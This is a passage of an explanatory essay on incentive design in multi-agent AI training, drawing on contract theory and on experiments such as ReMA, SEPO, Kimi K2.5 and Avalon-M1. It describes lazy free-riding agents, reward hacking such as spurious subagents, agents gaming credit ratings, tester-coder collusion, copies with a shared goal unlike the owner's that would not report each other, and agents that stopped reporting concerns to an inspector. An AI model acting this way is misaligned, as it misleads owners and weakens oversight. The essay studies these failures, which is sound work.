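Holmstrom's theorem assumes that team members divide a fixed sum, so a dollar paid to one can't also be paid to another. A training reward is only a number, so a developer can credit the whole output to each of a thousand agents. In the example, an agent with the reward e₁ + e₂ − e₁²/2 chooses full effort, and so does the other agent. The theorem therefore doesn't show that AI agents on a team must slack.

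It also depends on effort being a burden, and models don't get tired. The nearest equivalent is a token penalty, a deduction from the training score for each token (a word or piece of a word) that the model writes, which developers use to keep answers short and bills low. If the deduction matches what the tokens cost the owner, an agent that gets credit for the whole output still puts in the right amount of work. But if the deduction is twice that cost, the agent's reward is e₁ + e₂ − e₁², and it stops at half effort. The surplus is then 0.75, the same as when the developer splits the output.

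Even a correct penalty for token use can cause trouble when agents can push work onto each other. An agent penalized for its own tokens but not for its colleagues' gains by handing them a raw log to search, even when a short summary would have saved the team far more tokens than it took to write. Penalizing each agent for the whole team's tokens removes that gain but makes the score noisier.

A length limit has a different effect. If an agent may use 50,000 tokens and gains nothing by leaving some unused, it has no reason to save them, but it still has to choose what to use them for.

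### Several duties and a limited budget

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers who divide their attention among several duties when the employer can measure only some of them. They discuss a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would put more work into what the tests covered and less into curiosity, creative thinking, and speaking and writing well. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the harder it is to measure one duty, the weaker the reward should be for other duties that take attention away from it, and that the best contract may be a fixed wage.

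A coding agent with 50,000 tokens and a score for passing tests is in the teachers' position, since tokens it uses to make the code readable can't be used to pass the tests. But training has no good equivalent of the fixed wage. A teacher on a fixed wage may still teach well out of pride or habit, whereas a model that gets the same score whatever it does learns nothing from the score, so training doesn't change its behavior.

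Their advice on designing jobs is more useful here. They recommend making one person responsible for each task and putting the easily measured tasks in one job, with strong incentives, and the rest in another. An owner could have one agent write code that passes the tests and a second agent, which isn't scored on the tests, make the code readable. But their model is about tasks that compete for one worker's attention, and two agents that edit the same files can also undo each other's work. Splitting the job might then replace neglect by one agent with a conflict between two. Corts (2007), in *Teams versus individual accountability*, found that when multitask problems are severe, it may be better to make workers jointly accountable, and sometimes to have several of them share the tasks that are hard to measure.

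Holmstrom and Milgrom also point out that employers can restrict what a worker does instead of paying for results. This works well for AI agents. For example, if an agent might weaken tests to pass them, the owner can remove its permission to edit the tests. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), Holmstrom described how his work moved from narrow models of pay for performance to firms that rely heavily on non-financial tools like these.

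Rewards that depend on rank can lead to sabotage. Suppose two coding agents share a set of files, and the one that fixes more bugs gets the higher score. With an hour left, one agent can either fix 3 more bugs or lock a file the other needs, which prevents 4 fixes. Locking the file does more for its lead, but the owner loses 4 fixes instead of gaining 3. The economist Edward Lazear made a similar argument about employees in 1989. According to Holmstrom and Milgrom, he concluded that pay should be more equal where workers need to cooperate.

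Holmstrom found that comparing workers is useful only for the information it provides, such as whether a bad market gave everyone a bad month, and wrote that "competition per se is worthless". One common AI training method similarly scores each attempt at a task against the average of other attempts at it, which corrects for the task's difficulty. This scoring gives agents no reason to sabotage each other while every attempt runs in its own copy of the environment, but it could give them one if they worked in a shared environment.

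### How many agents to watch

Watching the agents more closely is the obvious remedy for hidden action. Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, asks how large a team should be when the owner can measure only its joint output, and only roughly. Ray takes an agent's effort to be the resources it spends. The owner sees the sum of the n agents' efforts plus random noise, whose variance is G(n)σ². Here σ² stands for how poor the measurement is, and G(n) grows faster than the team does. Each agent earns a fixed amount plus a bonus of b for every unit of measured output. For a given team size, the best bonus rate is

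b = q / (1 + r c G(n) σ²),

where q is the value of a unit of output, c reflects the cost of effort and r is how much the agents dislike variation in their pay.

When measurement gets worse, the owner can cut the bonus rate or the number of agents. Ray shows that the bonus rate needs to change less if the owner also adjusts the team size, and not at all if G(n) is a power of n. With G(n) = n², for example, the best bonus rate is always half of q, and a fourfold increase in σ² halves the best team size. Rasmusen and Zenger (1990), in *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts*, had already found that small teams of people can write more efficient contracts than large ones when the employer sees only joint output.

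Ray then adds a supervisor agent, which can spend resources to make the measurement more precise. The supervisor is also self-interested and does so only because noise makes its own bonus less predictable. Oddly, when measurement gets harder, the owner should weaken the supervisor's bonus, because the team is then smaller and needs less supervision.

These results depend on the agents' dislike of risk. Ray suggests that an AI agent might dislike risk because very low payoffs could use up its budget and make it shut down. But standard training pushes a model towards the highest average score, regardless of how much the score varies. Without a dislike of risk (r = 0 in Ray's formulas), the best bonus rate is q however noisy the measurement is, no team is too large, and the supervisor never monitors. Noise is still a problem for AI teams because it slows learning, an effect that Ray's formulas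 don't cover.

### When nearly aligned isn't enough

Most of this theory assumes one principal. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024), Sourbut, Hammond and Wood model several principals, each with their own agent. To measure an agent's alignment, they put its payoffs and its principal's on a common scale and calculate the distance between them. The alignment score falls as this distance grows, from 1 for identical preferences to 0 for opposite ones. An agent's capability is, roughly, the share of its achievable payoff that it obtains. They define similar measures for the agents as a group.

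In their example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway worth 6 to each and a coast road worth 2. If both take the motorway, each loses 3 to congestion, and if both take the coast road, each loses 2. The motorway is better for either car whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3 each. If they took different roads, they would get 8 between them instead of 6. They could end up with the lower total even if each car had exactly its passenger's preferences.

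Perfect alignment with a single owner would remove that conflict, because agents that all rank outcomes as the owner does also agree with one another, though they could still settle on a poor equilibrium. Sourbut and colleagues leave cases other than one agent per principal to future work, but their warning about imperfect alignment carries over. They prove that even when agents' preferences are arbitrarily close to identical, the only equilibrium can lose almost everything.

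A small speed bonus could do this. Suppose two agents each run between 0 and 100 checks on a release. The release is only as safe as the less thorough agent makes it, so each agent's score is the lower of the two numbers. If the numbers differ, the developer also gives 2 points to the agent that ran fewer checks and takes 2 from the other. When both run 100 checks, each scores 100, but either could score 101 by running 99. The other would then do best with 98, and so on down to zero. The only equilibrium is for neither to run any checks, although both agents and the owner would much prefer that both run 100. It would take an experiment to find out whether trained agents would go that far.

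Sourbut and colleagues also simulated random games with about ten outcomes. The principals did better as each measure rose, and alignment mattered more than capability. Alignment was also far easier to estimate, given data on everyone's payoffs. To estimate capability, the researchers had to assume they could observe the agents both alone and together. An owner who has seen the agents work only as a team therefore can't easily tell which one is weak.

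### The case for identical copies

Nearly all these conflicts disappear if the agents share the owner's goal. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that a worker who shares the employer's objective needs no incentive pay. No human workforce shares a goal completely, but copies of one AI model might.

Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, made this argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any job a person can. Dai wrote that companies stop growing because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number. Much of that cost comes from differences in values, which make people hide information and make employers pay for audits. A company whose workers were all AGIs loyal to its chief executive would avoid almost all of it. In the comments, Dai explained why this holds even when the copies know different things. A buyer won't tell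 a monopolist what a product is worth to them, because the monopolist would charge that much, but two copies with the same values can just ask each other for the information they need.

Patel (2025) imagines, in *What fully automated firms will look like*, a Google in which copies of an AI version of its chief executive replace all 30,000 middle managers, review every change to the code and pool what they learn. He writes that such a firm would have "no principal-agent problem", meaning that no employees would pursue something other than its profits, though he is only 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how these firms will work.

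This argument doesn't require the copies to have the same information or do the same job, only that they pursue the same result. Copies also share a training history, so they don't have conflicting habits from separate training. If the argument is right, an owner could avoid most of the problems described in this section by using one model throughout.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied to Dai that many coordination costs have nothing to do with values. His own difficulty in large companies had been that the plan was too big and complex to understand. Dai answered that divisions could run almost as separate firms, and Shah came to think that principal-agent problems were the bigger cost. His objection about complexity concerns miscoordination, so it doesn't show that copies have conflicting interests.

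Shah's point about specialisation is more damaging. Shah expects principal-agent problems between AI services if developers optimise each one for a particular task. Dai agreed, and saw this as a reason a single general AI would win out. Patel's firm could have the same problem, because its central model keeps producing specialised versions of itself. These versions may still share a goal if they differ only in what they know, but the argument about identical copies no longer applies if each version trains on a score for its own job.

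Even exact copies can have conflicting interests if their goal refers to themselves. Suppose training has rewarded a model for finishing its task. Two copies running side by side then both have the goal "finish my task", but "my task" refers to a different task for each. If only one of them can use the test server before the deadline, they rank the outcomes in opposite order. The copies of one model that sabotaged each other's rewrites of a program had this kind of goal.

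Dai's premise rules this out, since a copy that cared only about what the chief executive wanted would give up the server whenever the other task mattered more. The disagreement is about which goal training produces. When a model trains alone and its score depends on the task in front of it, "finish my task" and "do what the owner wants" usually earn the same score, so the score gives no reason to expect the second goal. Different contexts add to the difficulty, since one copy may have read the owner's complaints about slow releases and another the complaints about bugs. Two loyal copies could settle this by sharing what they had read, if each can trust the other's account.

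Copies may also share a goal that isn't the owner's. A commenter on Dai's post quoted Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which makes much the same argument about an AI system with perfectly loyal parts and adds that such loyalty would help the system pursue secret long-range goals. Patel expects a worse principal-agent problem between a firm's AI staff, who would know everything about the firm, and its shareholders, who would know no more than they do now. In a small team, a reviewer that is a copy of the coder may never compete with it, but the reviewer also has no reason to report what the coder does if their shared goal differs from the owner's.

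## Training experiments with one shared reward

In several training experiments, one agent on a team ended up doing nearly all the work while another contributed almost nothing, even though the agents were copies of one model and all received the same reward.

Researchers first saw this in simple games, years before they trained language models in teams. In *Value-Decomposition Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017), Sunehag and colleagues trained pairs of agents on a single team reward and described a "lazy agent" problem. One agent learns something useful early. When the other tries things out, it gets in the first agent's way and the team's reward drops, so training discourages the second agent from exploring and it never becomes useful. To address this, they trained a network to split the team's expected reward into a sum with one term per agent, so that each agent learns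 from its own term.

The lazy agent's reward doesn't conflict with the owner's goal. At that stage of training, the agent helps the team most by keeping out of the way. The team could do better if the agent kept practicing, but its first attempts would be clumsy, and training never gets past them.

### A reasoner that stopped reasoning

In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found lazy agents among language models too. This surprised them because their agents took turns. An empty reply leaves the next agent with less to work from, which should have discouraged laziness.

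In a set-up called ReMA, a planner and a reasoner share one model's weights but receive different instructions. The planner breaks a maths problem down and comments on progress, and the reasoner does the calculations. They alternate until the planner ends the exchange and the reasoner gives the final answer. The only reward is for a correct final answer, and training applies it equally to every turn.

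One problem was to count the ways to arrange the letters of ELLIPSE. The planner allowed for the repeated L but missed the repeated E, and calculated 7!/2! = 2,520. The reasoner returned a blank. The planner then ended the exchange, and the reasoner gave 2,520 as the answer instead of the correct 1,260.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much a reply mattered by blocking the model's attention to it, so that the model could no longer use it. They compared the model's predictions for the next step with and without the block. If the predictions barely changed, the reply had contributed little.

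Before training, the planner and the reasoner both had substantial influence, and the team solved 75.0% of MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. After standard training, the reasoner had much less influence than the planner, and the score fell to 74.4%. Adding instructions against trivial replies narrowed the gap and brought the score to 75.6%. With the training method fully repaired, the team scored 78.4%.

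The drop from 75.0% to 74.4% is only three problems, so it means little. Over seven maths benchmarks, standard training actually raised the team's average from 50.2% to 52.0%, but the same model trained to work alone reached 55.1%. The influence measurements are better evidence of laziness. As training went on, the reasoner's influence fell almost to zero while the planner's grew. (Low influence isn't always laziness, since a reasoner that checks a correct plan and confirms it also changes little.)

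### Dividing by the number of turns

Zhang and colleagues traced the problem to a detail of the training formula. ReMA uses a version of GRPO, a common method in which a model attempts the same problem several times. Each attempt gets an advantage, which is its score minus the average score, divided by the spread of the scores. Training makes the steps of an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. To stop long exchanges from dominating, ReMA also divides by the number of turns, T. The training push on turn t is therefore

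g_t = Z_t / T,

where Z_t is the push that the turn would get without the division.

Their theorem compares two exchanges that start the same way and earn the same final reward, a short one of T_S turns and a longer one of T_L turns. Let κ be the size of Z_t in the long exchange divided by its size in the short one. Training then reinforces the short exchange (T_L/T_S)/κ times as strongly as the long one. For example, if κ is 1 and the exchanges last two and four turns, training reinforces the short one twice as strongly. In the first 20 training steps, exchanges in which the reasoner left blanks or copied the planner consistently had fewer turns than the others.

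Dividing by length gives short exchanges a larger push, upwards when the answer is right and downwards when it is wrong. It therefore favours short exchanges among right answers and long ones among wrong answers, and the two effects cancel out for a habit with average success. The paper argues that training penalises short wrong exchanges less and so favours them too, but its own formula implies the opposite.

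The division can still favour a worse habit over a better one. Suppose that, early in training, the model tries three habits equally often:

| Habit | Turns | Correct answers | Compared with the 55% average | Divided by turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reasoner stays silent | 2 | 70% | +15 | +7.5 |
| both work well | 4 | 80% | +25 | +6.25 |
| both work but get muddled | 4 | 15% | −40 | −10 |

The division makes training strengthen silence the fastest, when it would otherwise strengthen good teamwork the most. Once the muddled habit has faded, the average rises to about 75% and silence begins to decline, but only if the model still tries good teamwork often enough to learn from it.

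### What the repair changed

Zhang and colleagues removed the division by turns and added two further terms to the advantage, each with a weight of 0.1.

One is a bonus for influence. For each step, they compare the probability the model gives to the next step with and without that step in view. A single comparison may depend on wording, so they average it over steps from different attempts that express nearly the same idea. Averaging over many situations is borrowed from the Shapley value, but this version needs no extra runs. The printed formula subtracts in the order that would give idle steps the higher score, which is presumably a mistake. A step can also have a lot of influence without being useful, such as when the planner adopts a confident mistake.

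The other term rewards well-chosen restarts. Once both roles contribute, exchanges get longer, and the reasoner can get stuck on its own earlier mistakes. The repaired version lets it discard its previous replies and start again. A restart earns a reward if hiding the old replies makes the final answer more likely when that answer is right, or less likely when it is wrong. The model rarely restarted by itself, so the researchers first trained it on solutions into which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had inserted faulty steps followed by a restart.

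They then took out one part at a time, again with a model of 7 billion parameters:

| Version | AIME24 | AMC23 | Gaokao2023en | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard ReMA training | 13.3% | 50.0% | 57.9% | 42.6% |
| full repair | 20.0% | 62.5% | 65.2% | 52.3% |
| division by turns kept | 13.3% | 55.0% | 63.6% | 47.9% |
| no influence bonus | 13.3% | 52.5% | 63.4% | 45.3% |
| no restarts | 16.7% | 57.5% | 63.9% | 50.6% |

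Every part helped, and restarts helped least. The AIME24 gap between 13.3% and 20.0% is only two of 30 problems, but the other columns mostly agree. The version that kept the division still did better than standard training on three of the four benchmarks, so the division is probably not the whole cause. The comparison measures only accuracy, not how much each part restored the reasoner's influence.

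The researchers tried an apparently simpler remedy, in which a separate model scored every turn, but training collapsed within about 30 steps. They attribute this to reward hacking, in which the agents raise the score without doing better work.

### Free-riding without a rival goal

The planner and the reasoner share the same weights and reward, so neither can gain at the other's expense. If a "conflict of interest" requires agents with different objectives, there is none here.

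The definition used so far is wider, since it also covers what an agent's training favours. In the theorem's case, the two exchanges earn the same reward, so there is no conflict if the model prefers the short one, because the owner loses nothing and saves some tokens. In the example with three habits, there is a conflict, because training temporarily favours silence over teamwork that gets more answers right. The official reward ranks the outcomes correctly, but the formula that turns it into a training signal doesn't, much as an inaccurate critic can mislead a team trained with COMA.

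An owner who looked for a secret goal in the reasoner would find none. Instructions to try harder recovered only part of the loss, while changing the training code fixed the problem. The result also qualifies Dai's case for identical copies, because a shared goal doesn't ensure that every copy does its part.

### Removing one agent and comparing

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, tried to give each agent credit for its own contribution. Their teams have a Thinker, which writes out reasoning, and a Solver, which reads it and answers. Under a shared reward, a useless Thinker gets full credit whenever the Solver is right.

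Their first method, CCPO, has the Solver answer both with and without the Thinker's message. The Thinker's raw credit is the team's score minus the Solver's score alone. This is a difference reward in which the default is the Thinker's absence. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the Thinker gets +1 when only the team is right, −1 when only the Solver alone is right, and 0 otherwise. Single comparisons are noisy. If the Solver is right 70% of the time with or without the message, a useless Thinker still gets +1 in 21% of cases and −1 in another 21%, but its average is zero.

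The researchers couldn't remove the Solver in the same way, because no agent would be left to answer. Instead, they rewarded it with a mixture of the team's score and the score it gets alone, giving the team's score more weight when the Thinker had recently been helpful.

On MATH500, CCPO beat the shared reward with all four models tested under GRPO, by 1.0 to 2.2 points. Each figure comes from one training run, and on 500 problems chance can easily move a score by two points. Results on other benchmarks were mixed. On AMC23, which has 40 problems, CCPO raised the score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 20.0% to 35.0% but lowered that of a 7-billion-parameter model from 57.5% to 45.0%, below its score before any training. CCPO also used more computing than the shared reward because of the extra answers.

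Removing the Thinker after training lowered the CCPO teams' MATH500 scores by 1.4 to 4.6 points, so their Solvers used its messages. But this can't show that CCPO reduced free-riding without the same test on teams trained with a shared reward.

### Letting the agents rate each other

Their second method, SEPO, avoids the extra answers by asking the agents who deserves the credit. Each agent rates itself and its colleague on a fixed scale. SEPO blends an agent's own rating with the one it received, and converts the results into shares w₁ and w₂ that add up to about 1. A program checks the final answer, and agent i's reward is

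+1 + 0.2 × (w_i − average w_i) if the answer is right,

−1 − 0.2 × (w_i − average w_i) if it is wrong.

The average is taken over several attempts at the same problem, so a large share increases both the credit for a right answer and the blame for a wrong one.

This gives the agents a reason to misreport. Suppose both agents give every rating as 0.5, and own and received ratings count equally. If the Thinker raises its self-rating to 1, its share goes from 50% to 60%. It gains slightly when the answer is right and loses as much when it is wrong, so overrating itself raises its expected reward if the team is right more than half the time. Lowering its rating of the other agent also increases its share. An agent that could tell when the answer was probably wrong would do best to rate itself low and the other agent high in those cases, and do the reverse otherwise. Its ratings would then reflect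 its confidence in the answer, regardless of who had done the work.

Subtracting the average removes the gain from praising oneself equally in every attempt, but attempts with more self-praise than the rest still score higher. The adjustment also can't exceed 0.2, so a wrong answer never scores higher than a right one. This limit offers less protection than it seems to, because methods such as GRPO divide by the spread of scores among attempts at the same problem. If all the attempts are right, only the ratings differ, and the division magnifies those differences to the usual scale of differences between right and wrong answers.

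Li and colleagues acknowledge that agents could exploit such ratings, but the results they report for SEPO are accuracies, which can't show whether the agents learned to do so. Their figures don't clearly support their conclusion that CCPO and SEPO both beat the shared reward under GSPO, a relative of GRPO. Across five benchmarks and two teams, each built on a single base model, accuracy averaged 47.0% with the shared reward, 46.9% with CCPO and 46.6% with SEPO. In a team that combined two different models, CCPO and SEPO did better, averaging 60.4% and 59.5% compared with 58.0% for the shared reward.

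Credit can also go to single messages or parts of them, rather than to whole agents. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026), one model again fills every role on the team, but credit for a useful statement or question applies only to the words that express it, not to repetition in the same message. Such methods are still rare. Of the 84 works that Zhang (2026) collected for *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, 23 give learning signals to whole agents and only two to single messages. Yang and colleagues propose handling failed jobs separately, by finding the first error and rewarding later attempts to repair it.

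### Comparing each agent with its own average

In *Dr. MAS*, Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) kept the same outcome reward for every agent and changed only how training scales it. GRPO normally compares each attempt's reward with the average across all attempts, but some agents take part in only a few attempts, often the difficult ones.

Suppose a team makes ten attempts at a question and gets nine right, so the average is 0.9 and the spread (the standard deviation) is 0.3. A search agent took part in only two of the attempts, one right and one wrong. Its advantages are (1 − 0.9)/0.3 = +0.33 and (0 − 0.9)/0.3 = −3. Training therefore pushes hard against whatever it did in the failed attempt and hardly rewards what it did in the successful one. Feng and colleagues prove that the typical squared size of agent k's updates grows with

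(σ_k² + (μ_k − μ)²) / σ²,

where μ and σ are the average and spread for the team, and μ_k and σ_k are those for the steps that agent k took. Here the factor is (0.25 + 0.16)/0.09, or about 4.6. Their remedy is to use (R − μ_k)/σ_k as the advantage, where R is the outcome reward. The search agent then gets +1 and −1, and the factor is 1.

One test used a team that answers questions by searching. A verifier decides whether the team needs more evidence, a search agent looks for it, and an answer agent writes the reply. With standard GRPO and a separate 7-billion-parameter model for each role, the verifier learned never to call the search agent. The team's average accuracy was 28.0%, compared with 42.1% for one model trained alone. With separate averages, the team reached 43.8%. The gains in the three other search set-ups were 1.1 to 2.4 points, so the method's main benefit was to prevent one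 severe failure. On maths, with a solver and a verifier, the method added 2.2 to 4.5 points.

The search agent also fell idle under a shared reward, but this was because another agent had stopped giving it work, not because it had become lazy. You couldn't tell which had happened from logs that showed only how much each agent did.

### Larger teams and other tasks

Most of these experiments used two roles, models with at most 14 billion parameters, and maths problems. One model can often solve a maths problem alone, so the team may do nearly as well when the other is idle. Idleness could be a worse problem on a job where only one agent can reach the customer database, or training might correct it faster because it would hurt the team's results so much. A program can also check maths answers, so the reward is close to what the owner wants. The experiments therefore can't show what happens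 when a whole team learns to satisfy a faulty score.

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) is the main exception, and is much larger. It trained a 120-billion-parameter model to play a chief executive and up to eight specialists in 147 training environments, including software, finance and research. Every agent received the same advantage, with no estimate of its individual contribution. Kimi K2.5's developers, who also trained a model to run teams, had instead frozen the subagents and trained only the orchestrator, partly because they found it too unclear which agent deserved credit.

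The shared advantage helped on some tasks. With eight specialists, the trained model scored 39.0% on a set of difficult mathematical proofs, against 23.8% when it worked alone, but teams did no better on coding benchmarks. Because the training signal was so noisy, each update used at least 200 groups of 16 attempts. Zarov and colleagues doubt that the method alone would scale to hundreds of agents.

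The researchers looked for signs of cooperation rather than for free-riding itself. The share of teams in which a specialist planned or offered to help a colleague rose from 10% to nearly 60% during training. Eight specialists wrote only about 2.3 times as much code as one, perhaps partly because many tasks had a fixed specification that needed only so much code. Output grew faster with team size on open-ended tasks. Without a test of each agent's influence, it is hard to say how much of the shortfall was due to free-riding.

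Cooperation at work didn't carry over reliably to other situations. Versions of the model from different stages of training played a public-goods game, in which a group does best if everyone pays into a common pot but each player does best by keeping its money. Contributions peaked at 81% of what the players had, fell to 31%, and recovered to about half. When players could punish each other, contributions stayed at 94% or more throughout.

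In another simulation, agents had the chance to take control from a human committee, but none did at any stage of training. Early in training, at least one agent in every run reported a concern to an independent inspector, but later this happened in at most 7% of runs. Zarov and colleagues suggest that the model stopped reporting because training never rewarded it for telling anyone outside the team, though their experiments don't isolate the cause.

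## Training experiments with separate or shaped rewards

An agent that shares a reward with others may do nothing, but it has little to gain from harming them. When developers score agents separately, one agent's gain can be another's loss. An experiment with the video game *Pong* showed that even a small change to separate rewards can make cooperating agents compete.

### From rivals to partners in Pong

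In *Pong*, two paddles knock a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the other misses. Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015), in *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a separate neural network to control each paddle. Each network received the whole screen as input and learned only from its own rewards.

The player who missed the ball always got −1. The player who scored got ρ, and the researchers trained pairs of players with nine values of ρ, from +1 to −1. With ρ = +1, the rewards were those of ordinary *Pong*, in which one player wins what the other loses. With ρ = −1, both players lost a point whenever the ball went out, so they had a common payoff. The game, the networks and the learning method stayed the same throughout.

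| Reward for scoring (ρ) | Paddle hits per point | Wall bounces per hit | Frames before serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 7.2 | 0.87 | 114 |
| +0.5 | 6.9 | 0.64 | 148 |
| 0 | 4.3 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −0.5 | 6.2 | 0.38 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 410 | 0.02 | 592 |
| −1 | 655 | 0.01 | 393 |

The rivals often hit the ball at an angle so that it bounced off the walls, while the partners hit it straight across. In some games, both partners moved to the top edge of the screen and kept the ball going almost indefinitely. These averages come from only ten test games per value, and the long rallies varied enormously in length from game to game, but the difference between 7 hits and several hundred is hard to attribute to chance.

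The change wasn't gradual. When ρ is −0.5, neither player gains anything from a point, so both should prefer a long rally. But this pair hadn't learned to work together, even though most of the conflict had gone, and their rallies were slightly shorter than those of the outright rivals. Tampuu and colleagues suggest that a learning method with more accurate estimates of future reward might have produced cooperation at higher values of ρ. Someone who saw only the rally lengths could easily have mistaken the pair's poor learning for a conflict of interest.

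The agents also learned not to serve when ρ was zero or less, because playing could then bring only penalties. The player who scored has to serve to restart the game, so play resumed only when one of the random moves built into the experiment launched the ball, after about 400 frames. With ρ = −1, the two agents had identical interests and both did well by not playing, but this does not help an owner who wants to see long rallies.

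### Raising the team's share during training

OpenAI mixed individual and team rewards in OpenAI Five, a team of five agents that played the video game *Dota 2*. Each agent controlled one character and had its own score, s_i, for things such as collecting gold and defeating opponents. Its training reward was

r_i = (1 − τ) s_i + τ s̄,

where s̄ is the average score of the five agents and τ, which OpenAI called "team spirit", is a number from 0 to 1. OpenAI raised τ during training. A low τ early on gives each agent a clear signal about its own play, when it still has to learn the basics. A high τ later makes it worth giving something up for the team.

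A reward that is half individual and half team reward can still lead an agent to make the same selfish choice as a purely individual one. Suppose agent A can take some gold worth 2 points to itself or leave it for agent B, for whom it is worth 3. The owner wants B to have it. With τ = 0.5, A's reward is 1.2 for taking the gold and only 0.3 for leaving it, because the team average divides B's 3 points by five. A does better to leave the gold only when τ is above 10/11, or about 0.91.

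Mixed rewards remain common for language models. Among the works that Zhang collected for the survey of training methods for agent teams, 15 use a hybrid of several kinds of reward, 10 use a purely shared reward and 4 a purely individual one. (Zhang chose the works by hand, so these counts don't measure how common each kind is in the field.)

### When one agent's work sets another's score

Separate rewards cause particular trouble when developers train two roles together and use one role's output to score the other. For example, if a coder earns a point when its program passes tests written by a tester, the developer also has to decide how to reward the tester.

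Scoring the tester only on whether the program passes or fails does not reward good tests. If the tester earns a point whenever the program fails, the two agents are set against each other, and the tester can score very well by writing tests that no correct program could pass, such as one that expects 2 + 2 to equal 5. If it earns a point whenever the program passes, both agents do best when the tests check nothing, which invites them to collude.

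A better rule scores the tester against something that neither agent can change. For example, the developer could keep a set of correct programs and a set of faulty ones, and reward a test for each faulty program it catches, but only if it accepts all the correct ones. This removes both of the easy tricks, but a test that accepts all the correct programs in the set might still reject a correct program written in an unusual way.

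A proposer that writes problems for a solver raises a similar difficulty. Let p be the share of attempts in which the solver gives the answer that the proposer has marked as correct. A reward of 1 − p favours difficult problems but is highest for impossible ones. The developer might instead use 4p(1 − p), which is zero for problems that the solver always or never gets right and highest, at 1, when p is one half. But if the solver guesses on a yes-or-no question with no true answer, p is also about one half. That question then earns about the same reward as a problem at the edge of the solver's ability, so a person or another system has to check that each problem has an answer.

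These incentives follow from the scoring rules alone. How quickly a model finds and exploits them depends on what it tries during training.

### Kimi K2.5: training only the orchestrator

The Chinese company Moonshot AI encountered a real case of such gaming when it trained its model Kimi K2.5 to run teams of agents. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report by the company's Kimi Team, describes how the orchestrator learned when to create subagents and what tasks to give them. The subagents were copies of the model saved earlier in its training, and they were frozen, meaning that further training did not change them.

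The orchestrator's reward had three terms:

r = λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish + r_perf.

The last term, r_perf, scores the result of the whole task. It wasn't enough on its own because orchestrators tended to do everything themselves, so they never learned whether delegating would have worked better. The Kimi Team calls this serial collapse. It is reasonable behaviour for an orchestrator that delegates badly, but, as in the lazy-agent problem, poor early performance prevents later learning. The first term, r_parallel, therefore rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents.

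But an orchestrator can increase its reward by creating subagents just to collect this bonus. Suppose it gets 70% of answers right working alone, but only 65% when it creates ten pointless subagents, because they distract it. If the subagents earn it a bonus of 0.1, its average reward still rises from 0.70 to 0.75. The Kimi Team describes creating many subagents without meaningfully dividing the task as reward hacking, and calls it spurious parallelism.

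The middle term, r_finish, addresses this by rewarding the share of subtasks that the subagents complete. Vague or impossible subtasks therefore earn less than sensible ones. The term probably does less to discourage trivial subtasks, such as looking up today's date, which any subagent can complete. It also depends on a reliable check that subtasks are complete. If the check relied only on the subagents' own reports, the orchestrator would gain by choosing subagents that declare success too early.

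The final safeguard is to reduce the weights λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training. In the example, the pointless subagents no longer increase the orchestrator's total reward once the bonus drops below 0.05. Unlike potential-based shaping, these bonuses can change which behaviour earns the most reward while they last, but by the end of training the reward depends only on the result. An orchestrator might still keep a wasteful habit from earlier in training if the habit barely lowers r_perf.

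### Counting only the slowest branch

The Kimi Team also changed how it counted the orchestrator's use of time. It divides a job into stages. In each stage, the orchestrator takes a step of its own and may start a group of subagents that work at the same time. The number of critical steps is

critical steps = Σ [ S_main(t) + max S_sub,i(t) ],

where the sum runs over the stages t, S_main(t) is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in that stage, and the maximum is the number taken by the slowest subagent.

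Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to start three subagents, which need 10, 12 and 40 steps. The team takes 63 steps, but only 41 are critical (the orchestrator's one plus the slowest subagent's 40). Splitting the longest job evenly between two subagents reduces the critical steps to 21. Splitting the 10-step job doesn't reduce them, because the team still has to wait for the slowest subagent. Under a limit on critical steps, the orchestrator therefore benefits from dividing work when that shortens the wait.

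This measure fits an owner who wants fast answers. It fits less well if the owner also cares about the bill, because extra subagents add nothing to the count unless one of them is the slowest in its stage. Twenty subagents that each take 30 steps in the same stage count the same as one. An owner who pays for every token would want the measure to include total work as well, because otherwise the orchestrator will be rewarded for a different kind of efficiency than the owner wants.

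The training tasks also encouraged delegation. Some required searching many independent sources, and others required several separate lines of reasoning, so one agent could hardly finish within its limits. The orchestrator received no instructions to use subagents, but its accuracy and the amount of parallel work both rose gradually during training.

On broad searches, the finished system had an F1 score of 79.0%, compared with 72.8% for a single agent, and was up to 4.5 times faster. F1 combines how many of the right items a system found with how many of the items it found were right. Kimi's announcement of the model reports an 80% reduction in running time in internal tests, with teams of up to 100 subagents and 1,500 tool calls. The next version, K2.6, can use up to 300 subagents, according to Zhang. These results are evidence that the team was useful, but comparing it with a single agent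 doesn't measure how well r_finish had stopped the gaming.

### What freezing the subagents leaves unsolved

The Kimi Team froze the subagents, so it didn't have to divide credit among them. The orchestrator treats their replies as outside information, like web search results. The subagents also can't learn to free-ride or to mislead the orchestrator during this training, because the training doesn't update them.

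They do keep any bad habits they already had. Suppose that earlier training rewarded confident answers, and a subagent now invents a figure one time in ten. The orchestrator can't correct this. It can learn to send two subagents to look for every figure and compare their answers, which makes errors rarer but roughly doubles the cost. If it learns to work around the faults of one particular set of subagents, those precautions may be useless or even harmful when the owner replaces the set. (*Kimi K2.5* does describe a switch from small subagents to larger ones during training, so the orchestrator saw some variety, though the reason given for this was efficiency.)

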